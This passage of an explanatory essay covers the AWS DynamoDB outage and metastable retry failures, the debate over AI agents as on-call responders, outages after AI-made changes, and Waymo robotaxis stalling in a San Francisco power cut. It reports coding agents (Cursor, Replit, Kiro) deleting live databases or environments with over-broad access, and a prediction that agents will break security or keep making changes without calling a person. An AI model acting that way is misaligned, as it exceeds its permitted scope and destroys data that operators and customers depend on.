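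Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying further plans, so the automation could not repair the error. This race condition could not have occurred with a single Enactor. AWS had added the others as a safeguard, and they became part of the cause, much as Perrow would expect.

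The entry became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time (2:48 a.m. in Virginia). New connections to DynamoDB failed immediately, both for customers and for Amazon's own services. By 12:38 a.m. Pacific time, engineers had traced the problem to the directory. By 1:15 they had found a temporary way for some internal services to connect, which also repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored the directory by 2:25. Customers' computers keep copies of directory entries for a while, so some could not connect until 2:40.

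### Why the repair did not restore the region

By 2:25 a.m. the directory was correct and the database worked, but other systems had fallen behind and could not catch up. The phases of the failure partly overlapped.

| Phase | Time (Pacific) | Length | How engineers regained control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty directory entry | 11:48 p.m.–2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min | Restored the entry by hand |
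| Backlog in server management | 2:25–5:28 a.m. | 3 h 3 min | Throttled incoming work and restarted some of the managing computers |
| Delayed network configuration | 5:28–10:36 a.m. | 5 h 8 min | Reduced the load on the system that distributes it |
| Faulty health checks | 5:30 a.m.–2:09 p.m. | 8 h 39 min | Switched off the automatic removal of capacity from 9:36 a.m. |
| Return to normal limits | 11:23 a.m.–1:50 p.m. | 2 h 27 min | Lifted the throttles step by step |

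The backlog began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager controls the physical machines that run them. It holds a lease on each machine, a temporary record of that control, and must check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks depended on the DynamoDB database, so the leases slowly expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

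When DynamoDB came back, the manager began renewing the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before the manager could complete them. It queued new attempts, which also timed out. The manager was running at capacity but making no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

The engineers had no recovery procedure for this, and they worked carefully to avoid further damage. They tried several measures, which AWS does not describe. At 4:14 they limited the incoming work and began to restart selected computers that ran the manager. A restart emptied the computer's queue, so the next renewals finished in time. By 5:28 every machine had a lease again. Customers could start servers, though many of their requests still failed because of the limits.

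The new servers then could not communicate. A program called Network Manager distributes the network configuration that each server needs before other computers can reach it. Changes to these configurations had piled up during the night, and by 6:21 the delays were growing. Engineers reduced the load on Network Manager, and it caught up after about four more hours.

The late configurations caused another safeguard to take working equipment out of service. AWS regularly tests its load balancers and the servers behind them, and removes any that fail from use. That morning the testing system was using new servers whose network configuration had not arrived, so its tests sometimes failed on healthy equipment. The same equipment would pass the next test, so the system kept removing working capacity and restoring it. These changes put more load on the testing system and delayed its tests. The delays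 triggered an automatic transfer of traffic away from whole parts of the region, which removed still more capacity and left some applications with too little.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic transfer. This brought all the healthy load balancers back into service and ended the connection errors. A failed test normally means broken equipment, but the engineers could work out that many tests were failing for one common reason, which the testing system could not take into account. They switched the transfer back on at 2:09 p.m., so this was an intervention in Herrmann's sense.

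Similar problems appeared in many other services. AWS limited background jobs in Lambda, which runs small programs on demand, to leave capacity for requests whose senders were waiting for an answer. In Redshift, which analyses large amounts of data, automation tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, but it couldn't start the replacements. Engineers stopped this backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m. but didn't finish restoring the affected Redshift customers until 4:05 the next morning. At first, customers also couldn't file support requests. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account data gave it wrong answers. The designers had prepared for requests to that system to fail, but not for wrong answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

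Unlike the operators in Spain, AWS's engineers had time, because no phase of the failure escalated within seconds. They also had a partly safe stopped state, because servers that were already running let them turn new requests away without harming most existing customers. They had authority over every component. They spent most of their time understanding the problem, needing almost two hours to find a way out of the lease backlog and then only 74 minutes to renew all the leases.

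AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition. It also announced new tests of recovery from expired leases, throttling based on queue length, and a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can lose when health checks fail. The capacity limit may be the most useful change, because it reduces the damage from a wrong automatic decision even if nobody foresaw the cause.

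### Overload that outlasts its cause

Researchers call a failure metastable if it continues after its trigger has gone. The lease backlog fits this definition well, because the missing directory entry that triggered it was restored at 2:25 a.m., but the manager stayed stuck until engineers intervened. The later phases fit less clearly. Network Manager worked through its backlog under a reduced load, and health checks kept failing because configurations were still arriving late.

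Huang and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, and *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that retries sustained more than half of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites the same study as finding that at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. A retry is a request that a program sends again after getting no answer within a set time. This is sensible when a single message is lost, but if the service is slow because it has too many requests, retries make it slower.

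A small example shows why the overload can last. A service can answer 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A client that gets no answer within five seconds resends its request once. A fault then cuts the capacity to 200 requests a second for one minute. The queue grows by at least 80 requests a second, so at least 4,800 are waiting at the end of the minute.

The fault then disappears, and the service can answer 300 requests a second again. But a new request has to wait at least 16 seconds in the queue. Its sender gives up after five seconds and tries again, so the service now receives 280 new requests and 280 retries a second, and the queue grows by 260 a second. The service stays busy, mostly answering requests whose senders have stopped waiting.

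In general, let *c* be the number of requests the service can answer per second, *n* the number of new requests, and *r* the number of times a client repeats an unanswered one. In normal operation the service copes as long as *n* is less than *c*. Once every request times out, it receives *n* · (1 + *r*) requests a second. It can therefore be stable in normal operation and also stay stuck after a disturbance if

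*c* / (1 + *r*) < *n* < *c*

In the example, this range runs from 150 to 300. Engineers could end the overload by turning customers away, but they would have to cut new requests from 280 to below 150 and wait for the queue to drain. They could also empty the queue, as the AWS engineers did by restarting computers. The system then answers new requests in time, so their senders stop repeating them. Turning some customers away at the same time helps, because the clients whose requests disappeared with the queue will soon send them again.

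A service that never accepts more than 150 requests a second avoids the trap but leaves half its capacity unused. Leveson and colleagues described this drawback of loose coupling. If clients repeat each request three times, the safe limit falls to 75 requests a second.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, simulated a similar case in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025). Their server could answer ten requests a second on average and received 9.5. Requests timed out after nine seconds and could be retried up to three times. They raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned it to 9.5. Ten minutes later, the queue was still full. Cutting the load to eight new requests a second was enough for a quick recovery. By the formula above, the cut would have to be much larger, but the formula assumes that every request times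 out. In the simulation, waiting times varied and some requests presumably got through.

Their calculations also show that a longer queue can slow recovery, which took far longer once the queue could hold more than about 75 requests. Designers use long queues to absorb bursts of demand, but at ten answers a second, the last of 75 requests waits about seven and a half seconds, close to the nine-second limit.

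*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) traces such failures to components that are each designed to stabilise themselves. After a shock, the client repeats its requests and the server works through its queue. Both responses are reasonable, but each makes the other component's situation worse, as with the controller and TCAS over Überlingen. The paper also describes a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down. Such failures can therefore appear as oscillation as well as overload, and the alternating health checks at AWS may be another example.

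Operators often have to take drastic measures, such as restarting the system or cutting communication between its parts. Farahbakhsh and colleagues would rather prevent the problem. Clients can wait longer before each retry, or the server can keep retries in a separate queue and answer original requests first. The researchers prefer the separate queue because it does not make clients wait longer. A server can also drop requests whose senders have given up, but *Cancellation Is Not Enough* describes an overloaded language-model server that did this and still collapsed under retries.

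Metastable failures limit human intervention differently from the delays calculated earlier. An intervention after three hours can work as well as one after three minutes, but waiting does not help. Operators have to recognise that repairing the original fault will not be enough, and then turn customers away from a service that looks repaired.

### Should an AI agent answer the alarm first?

At many software companies, a program pages the engineer on call when an alarm goes off, often at night, and she has to find out whether the problem is real. AI agents can now do part of this work. These are programs built on language models that can use other software and carry out several steps by themselves.

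The software engineer Boris Tane argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that AI agents should respond first and call a person only for novel problems. He is building a company on this idea. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely because engineers' attention is scarce. Agents could follow up thousands of weak signals, such as a slightly longer queue, before they become outages. They could examine several explanations at once, close false alarms, fix what they can and hand the rest to an engineer with the evidence already collected. Tane also wants them to test every software change for harm before it goes live. Since agents already write much of the code, he argues, human investigation now limits how fast companies can work.

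Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He accepts that agents will solve many problems and that an automatic operator must be complex to handle many different situations. But he considers AI agents the most complex software people have ever built, and putting them in charge of operations adds that complexity to the system. He predicts that one day they will meet a problem they can't handle and, instead of calling a person, try to fix it and make it worse. People will then have to understand the original problem, the agents' changes and the agents themselves, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

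Hochstein worries partly that agents act in ways people do not expect. He cites a talk by OpenAI at the security conference Black Hat about incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He compares the agents, in how they pursue their goals, to a colleague who uses unknown software flaws to break through internal security and get her work done. He expects more capable models to be harder to predict, whereas people have a lifetime's practice at predicting one another.

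People also make failures worse by trying to repair them, as Knight's technicians did when they spread the fault to all eight servers. Hochstein's scenario is therefore familiar, and an agent would be an improvement if it made failures worse less often than people do. But Knight's technicians knew what they had just changed, while an engineer who arrives after an agent has made twenty changes first has to reconstruct them. Engineers who see only the exceptional alarms would also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned. The evidence an agent collects saves time, but it may be the wrong evidence if the agent has misunderstood the problem.

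Tests so far support parts of both positions. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in running test systems, with harmless disturbances mixed in. The agents found the cause in 38 to 73% of cases and repaired the failure in 40 to 79%, depending on the agent and the model. The best repair rate was higher than the best diagnosis rate, so at least some repairs worked without a correct diagnosis. The agents did well on faults in applications but much worse on other kinds of failure. The 90 failures include metastable ones, such as a hotel booking system whose clients wait only 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. When several faults occurred together, agents tended to reach only partial conclusions.

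Newer models have since overtaken the ones that produced these results. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on 20 demanding tasks with real open-source applications, and the best configuration solved 64.3%. A pass rate does not settle the dispute, because a harmless wrong guess and a destructive repair both count as failures. The failures included wrong diagnoses and incomplete repairs, but also what Hochstein fears, unsafe changes that damaged something else. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) comes closer to his scenario by continuously introducing new faults into a running service, so that they overlap.

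Much of the disagreement depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In one version of Tane's proposal, the agent only proposes a change to the code, and an engineer accepts or rejects it. In another, the agent makes the repair itself. Hochstein's scenario can occur only in the second version. Tane recommends starting by giving an agent read-only access for two weeks, on the alarm that engineers most often ignore, and comparing its conclusions with theirs. An agent with read-only access can still dismiss a real alarm and lose time, but it cannot make the failure worse.

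Anthropic has adopted part of the idea. *Claude on call* describes how the company uses its AI model Claude as first responder when its process for building and releasing software fails. Claude reads the alarms, compares them with written criteria and decides whether to page the engineer on duty or wait until morning. It also suggests changes to the criteria. People no longer have to check every alarm, but an engineer may sleep through a problem the criteria don't cover.

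### Outages after AI-made changes

AI agents can also cause the failures that operators have to repair. *SRE-Marathon* cites a study of one large cloud service in which errors in code and configuration caused 39.5% of serious incidents. Agents now make many changes to code and configuration, and several outages in 2025 and 2026 followed from these changes. The companies involved often dispute how much the AI contributed.

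The clearest case involves PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. It deleted the company's entire live database in about nine seconds, as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

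Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token, a kind of digital key, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, much more than the task required. On Railway's website, customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion. The agent instead used the interface for programs, which deleted the data immediately, and backups no longer appeared on the customer's screen. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface for programs.

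Abdelwahab admits these faults but also blames the agent's behaviour. He writes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. Railway has an interest in this explanation because it draws attention away from the company's own interface. The new 48-hour delay is still convincing, because it gives almost anybody time to intervene, which nobody can do within nine seconds.

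Excessive trust played a part in other failures. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and its database when a set-up error on a new laptop led Claude Code to treat the real system as a duplicate. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He recovered the data with help from AWS.

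Amazon disputes the role of AI in its own incidents. In December 2025, a tool AWS customers use to track their spending failed in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent Kiro make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

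Amazon attributed the incident to "user error", because somebody had given a role too many permissions. It said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence. The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon first called this claim entirely false, and a spokesperson later said the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

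Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. But permissions determine only what an agent can do. An engineer with the same access would probably have hesitated to delete a working environment, so the agent's choice was also a cause. Amazon sells such agents and has a reason to play down that choice. After the incident, it required a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that the lack of a human check mattered.

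In March 2026 Amazon's shop had four serious incidents within a week. In one of them, customers could not pay or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note that described a trend of incidents and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among its features. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI was gone from the document by the time of the meeting.

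Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved code written by AI. It said an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The Financial Times also reported that less experienced engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing such a rule. Amazon's statement may well be accurate for that week, but the briefing note covered several months. Even on Amazon's account, a person formally made the decision but relied on the tool's advice without checking it.

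Surveys suggest that such incidents are common, though the best-known figure should be treated with caution. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies had seen an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. Undo, a debugging company that would profit from such worries, published the survey, and "linked" can mean many things. The respondents also said that 35% of AI-written code went live before their teams fully understood it. If this is roughly right, it matters more for intervention than the number of incidents, because engineers will have to repair code that none of them has fully understood.

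AI can contribute to an outage even when people make every change. In November 2026, an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency failed, as did services at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the failures to badly installed security patches, according to *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026). AI models now find security flaws so fast that companies rush to fix them before attackers can exploit them with similar models. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in this work. Two other large failures that month, at Microsoft and in the US air traffic network, had no known link to AI, according to Roda's *When nobody checks the work*.

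Opinions differ on whether the patching failures were avoidable. Amit Shah, who heads an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers some disruption unavoidable until companies have fixed the underlying flaws. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. The comparison is fair about the urgency, but a road authority knows which traffic a closed bridge will hold up, whereas Shah's account suggests that people approving patches often don't know which systems they will disrupt.

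## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at some of the dark crossings to wait for advice from staff who had more requests than they could answer. The backlog was similar to the one at AWS, except that the requests were waiting for people instead of programs. The stopped cars held up traffic, an ambulance and fire crews.

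### How remote assistance works

Waymo's cars drive themselves. If the driving software can't determine with confidence how to proceed, it sends a request for advice to a staff member in an office, who may be thousands of miles away. This is called remote assistance. The staff member doesn't drive the car, and the software can follow the advice or reject it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the assistants do not watch the cars continuously, so the software must detect a problem before an assistant can help. The assistant then works out the situation and decides what to do, and the software acts. The connection delay is typically 150 milliseconds one way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad, but the wait for a free assistant can be long.

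In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This was two months after the power cut, so the figure is only a rough guide to staffing that evening. The assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and most can only give advice. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, only a special team in the United States, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car.

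Outsiders can't easily judge how much the cars depend on this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes the answers of seven companies that run or develop automated vehicles. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff assist the cars. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car and its assistant have to be safe in combination. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he expects robotaxis to need remote assistants for longer than the industry hopes.

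### From dark signals to blocked streets

The first traffic signals failed at about noon. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns. In some cases it also sends an assistant a request to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service, Waymo (2026) says this worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning some cars to their depots, but only because its own buildings had lost power.

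At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark crossings. At 5:55 Waymo suspended its taxi service and hurried to park the cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

At a hearing of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, on 2 March 2026, Waymo gave two reasons for not suspending service sooner. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when electricity would return had been too optimistic. Both reasons are understandable, but together they led Waymo to keep cars on the road while conditions got worse.

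Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of the cars drove in the area without power at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car cannot go on without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car.

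These figures do not give a failure rate for dark crossings. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as a congested merge or another stationary vehicle, and that nobody has checked whether every car needed help. A two-minute stop also counts the same as a forty-minute one. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), in its summary of the hearing, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once. SFCTA also records that Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that in January the company had refused to give the CPUC the number of stalled cars, calling it a trade secret. Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later.

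The effect on emergency services is better documented. At least three cars directly hindered them. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters found robotaxis in their path on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's emergency crews did this in at least two of them.

Those crews had a telephone line for this situation. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times and were kept on hold for long periods, once for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on this line. The same event thus overloaded both the cars' source of help and the line the city used to complain about them. Mayor Daniel Lurie got through almost at once by contacting the company's leadership himself, but a city can hardly rely on its mayor's phone contacts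 as an emergency procedure. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* says he asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets.

### How a queue of 600 cars can form

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue grows. Suppose twenty assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they clear 40 a minute. If 60 requests a minute arrive for half an hour, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and 600 cars are waiting at the end. At 40 answers a minute, the last of them waits 15 minutes.

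In general, if *n* requests arrive per minute and the assistants can answer *c*, then after *t* minutes

backlog = (*n* − *c*) · *t*  and  waiting time of the last car = (*n*/*c* − 1) · *t*

The assistants in the example still take half a minute to give each answer. Nearly all the delay comes from cars waiting in the queue, so training the assistants to decide a little faster, or shortening the connection delay by some milliseconds, would not help much.

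The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same pace. In a fleet of fixed size the pace would drop, because a waiting car does not reach the next crossing. Suppose there are 900 cars, and each sends a request after every 15 minutes of driving. When all of them are moving, they send 60 requests a minute. But the assistants can release only 40 cars a minute, and each of these drives for 15 minutes before it stops again, so no more than 600 cars can be moving at once. The other 300 stand still, and each stop lasts seven and a half minutes. If the company sent out another 100 cars, 600 would still be moving and 400 would be standing still.

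A company can therefore reduce service without suspending it completely. In this example, taking somewhat more than 300 cars off the road would let the assistants keep up with the rest. AWS's engineers similarly limited incoming work. But a car driving to a depot may meet more dark signals, so it should park nearby if it can.

On ordinary days, twenty assistants would be plenty for this fleet. Suppose each of the 900 cars sends a request once every 45 minutes on average, for unrelated reasons such as a badly parked van or a fallen branch. The fleet would then send an average of 20 requests a minute. The number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so a minute with more than 40 requests would occur roughly once a month. The assistants would clear the surplus in the next minute.

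A larger fleet seems to make staffing easier still, because busy and quiet cars balance out better. Chance variation grows only with the square root of average demand. Ten times as many cars would send an average of 200 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a capacity of 263 would be as safe against chance variation as 40 was for the small fleet. The large company would need capacity only about a third above its average demand, while the small one needs twice its average.

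All of this assumes that cars request help independently. A power cut makes every car in the area send the same request at the same time, so busy cars no longer balance out quiet ones. If requests triple, the small fleet sends 60 a minute to staff who can answer 40, and the large fleet sends 600 to staff who can answer 263. After half an hour, the last car in the queue waits 15 minutes in the small fleet and about 38 in the large one. A company that sets its staffing by ordinary days therefore becomes more vulnerable to such events as it grows. Waymo's fleet had been growing fast, giving more than three times as many rides in 2025 as in 2024.

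Keeping enough assistants on duty for the worst hour of the year would be very expensive, since most of them would be idle the rest of the time. Companies can instead call in extra staff when a surge begins, but a backlog forms before they arrive. The supervisors at the hearing heard that companies could get more people onto the street quickly by paying workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to help stalled cars in person.

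### One jam or many separate cars

Some of the robotaxis blocked each other. Fortune quotes a resident who counted five at the crossing outside his home. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, and that this is difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

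Suppose three robotaxis are lined up at a dark signal, all waiting for an answer. If an assistant answers the third car first, it still cannot move, and the answer may be out of date by the time the road is clear. An assistant who could see the whole crossing would start with the car at the front. She could also tell all three at once that the signal is dark, since this is true for every car that arrives there. When each car sends a separate request, the staff answer the same question repeatedly, and nobody has the task of noticing that the questions have a common cause.

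Smith wrote within days of the power cut and described his explanations as speculation. He suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connections or rejected the advice they received. He also suspected a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo later confirmed that requests exceeded its capacity to answer them, but did not describe the order in which assistants took them. It has since set up a form of triage for operational problems, which suggests that it saw room to improve how requests were sorted.

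The connection could still fail another time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also hit mobile phone networks, and a car without a connection cannot get human help. Companies say that their vehicles then reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over. Smith has argued for years that the engineering standard behind this term sets no minimum for how safe the stopping place has to be. Stopping in a moving lane where a human driver would not stop protects the passengers from a wrong turn at the crossing, but it creates a new problem for the traffic behind. Smith would arguably not classify a car that does this as level 4, the grade of automation in which a vehicle can always bring itself to safety without human help. In the terms used earlier, a robotaxi has a safe stopped state at the kerb but not in the middle of a crossing.

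Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. He also asked what would happen after an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis might block the roads.

The timeline supports Koopman's criticism of the management. Signals had been dark for five hours before requests about them surged, and Waymo had no automatic alert for a sudden rise in such requests. After the surge began, Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend the service. Koopman's separation of management from software is less clear-cut, because the software produced the requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small, and kept them as it grew. The checks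 made sense for each car but not when hundreds of cars were in the same power cut. Someone responsible for the whole service would have had to notice this, so Koopman's judgment holds even if the remedy lies partly in the software.

At the hearing, Waymo's representatives apologised, took "full responsibility" for the communication failures, and agreed with the city that emergency crews should not have to remove its cars. In its filing to the CPUC, however, Waymo said the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rule-making, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly and it had already made improvements.

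### What fewer questions trade away

The most important of these improvements reduces the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and tell the whole fleet. Cars that come to dark signals there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an automatic alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, so that it can act earlier, and has trained more of the staff who answer the emergency line.

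The change removes the cause of the backlog, which adding more assistants would not do. It also replaces many small human decisions with one large one, because somebody has to decide where the blackout is and when it ends. Central control works best in cases like this, where the same information applies to every car in the area and the company can get it faster than each car could work it out.

The cars lose an assistant's second opinion at each crossing. The software can infer from a power cut why a signal is dark, but not whether a cyclist without lights is approaching or a police officer is directing traffic by hand, as officers did at some crossings that evening. It now has to judge such things alone more often. If it makes a systematic mistake, all the cars will make it, whereas tired or distracted assistants make different mistakes.

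How serious this loss is depends on how often an assistant's answer prevented a mistake. If the assistants confirmed practically every request, the checks took a lot of time and added almost no safety, but if they said no to one request in fifty, the checks may have prevented a number of collisions that evening. Waymo has not published how often they said no. The 7,000 successful crossings can't be used to work out how much the checks helped, because they include crossings with and without a confirmation.

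Remote assistants can also give bad advice. The senator's report cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but this car's software did not. Overloaded assistants are probably more likely to make such mistakes, which is another reason to reserve their time for questions that need a person.

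Waymo's crash record makes it more plausible that the software can manage with fewer confirmations. At the hearing, the company said its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. For its driverless service as a whole, it reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. These are the company's own comparisons, but even if they are somewhat too favourable, the benefit is large, and one evening of blocked streets does not cancel it.

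The figures come from a service that still requested confirmation, though, so they cannot show how safe it will be without those requests. They also leave out the kind of harm that occurred in December. Crash statistics count collisions, so they don't include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late because a robotaxi blocked its way. An average over many millions of miles is also a poor guide to rare days when a whole fleet gets into difficulty at once.

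The change also gives the fleet an instruction only for power cuts. After an earthquake or during a flood, the cars may all need help with a situation that nobody prepared for. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans, drawn up with local officials, that assume connections will be lost and assistants overwhelmed. San Francisco has asked Waymo to work with it on such plans.

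### Rules in California and Texas

San Francisco could not impose such plans, because California regulates robotaxis at the state level. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the vehicles, and the CPUC issues permits for the passenger service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026. Several of them correspond closely to failures from the night of the power cut.

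| New rule | Situation on 20 December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds | One caller waited 53 minutes |
| Local emergency officials can close an area electronically, and companies must direct their cars out of it within two minutes | A robotaxi intruded on a fire scene, and a firefighter had to deal with it |
| Companies must report cars that people had to retrieve or drive away, and whether several stopped at once | The DMV learned of such cases from news reports and social media |
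| The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area or hours | It could only suspend or revoke a permit, or ask for voluntary limits |

Most of the rules were conceived before the power cut. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) traces the first draft to August 2024. That year the legislature also passed AB 1777, which required the emergency line and the electronic closures, after San Francisco's emergency services complained about robotaxis blocking their way, many of them from the rival company Cruise. The DMV published its last changes for comment in January and February 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, so it could have taken the power cut into account, but the main ideas were already in place. San Francisco's officials had foreseen the problem fairly accurately,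 but the companies did not yet have to meet the requirements when it occurred.

The rules for emergency calls will be hardest to meet in a citywide emergency, the situation they are meant for. A company can easily answer within 30 seconds when one car is in the way. In a citywide emergency, it can do so only if the people on the emergency line have no other duties and can decide what a car does next. The two-minute limit applies to the instruction to leave, which a robotaxi stuck behind four others may be unable to follow.

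The reporting rule covers only cars that a person has to retrieve or drive away, so it leaves out a robotaxi that blocks a crossing for twenty minutes, receives its answer and drives on. Of the 1,593 stops in December, at most about 63 would have appeared in these reports. The CPUC's count of stops longer than two minutes includes such stops, but in January Waymo tried to keep those numbers confidential.

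From 1 July 2026, police officers can also cite a company when its car breaks a traffic rule, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The citation makes it clear who has to explain the violation, but liability law determines whether anyone must also pay for any harm.

The DMV has also set standards for training and licensing remote assistants. Missy Cummings, a researcher at George Mason University, had called for regulation of remote assistance after the power cut, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Training improves individual answers but does not shorten a queue of requests. For that, the number of assistants per car matters, as does the company's plan for when they cannot keep up.

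Texas requires less. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) explains that, under a 2025 law, companies have needed state authorisation to run automated vehicles commercially since 28 May 2026. A company certifies, among other things, that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails and that it has given the state a plan for how emergency crews should deal with them. The public can file safety complaints online. This law was not a response to the San Francisco power cut either, but Texas has had similar trouble. In March 2026 a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance that was heading to a mass shooting. Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026) reports that an Austin fire department official wants rules that give emergency crews more authority to take control of the vehicles. California's AB 1777 already lets crews move a car.

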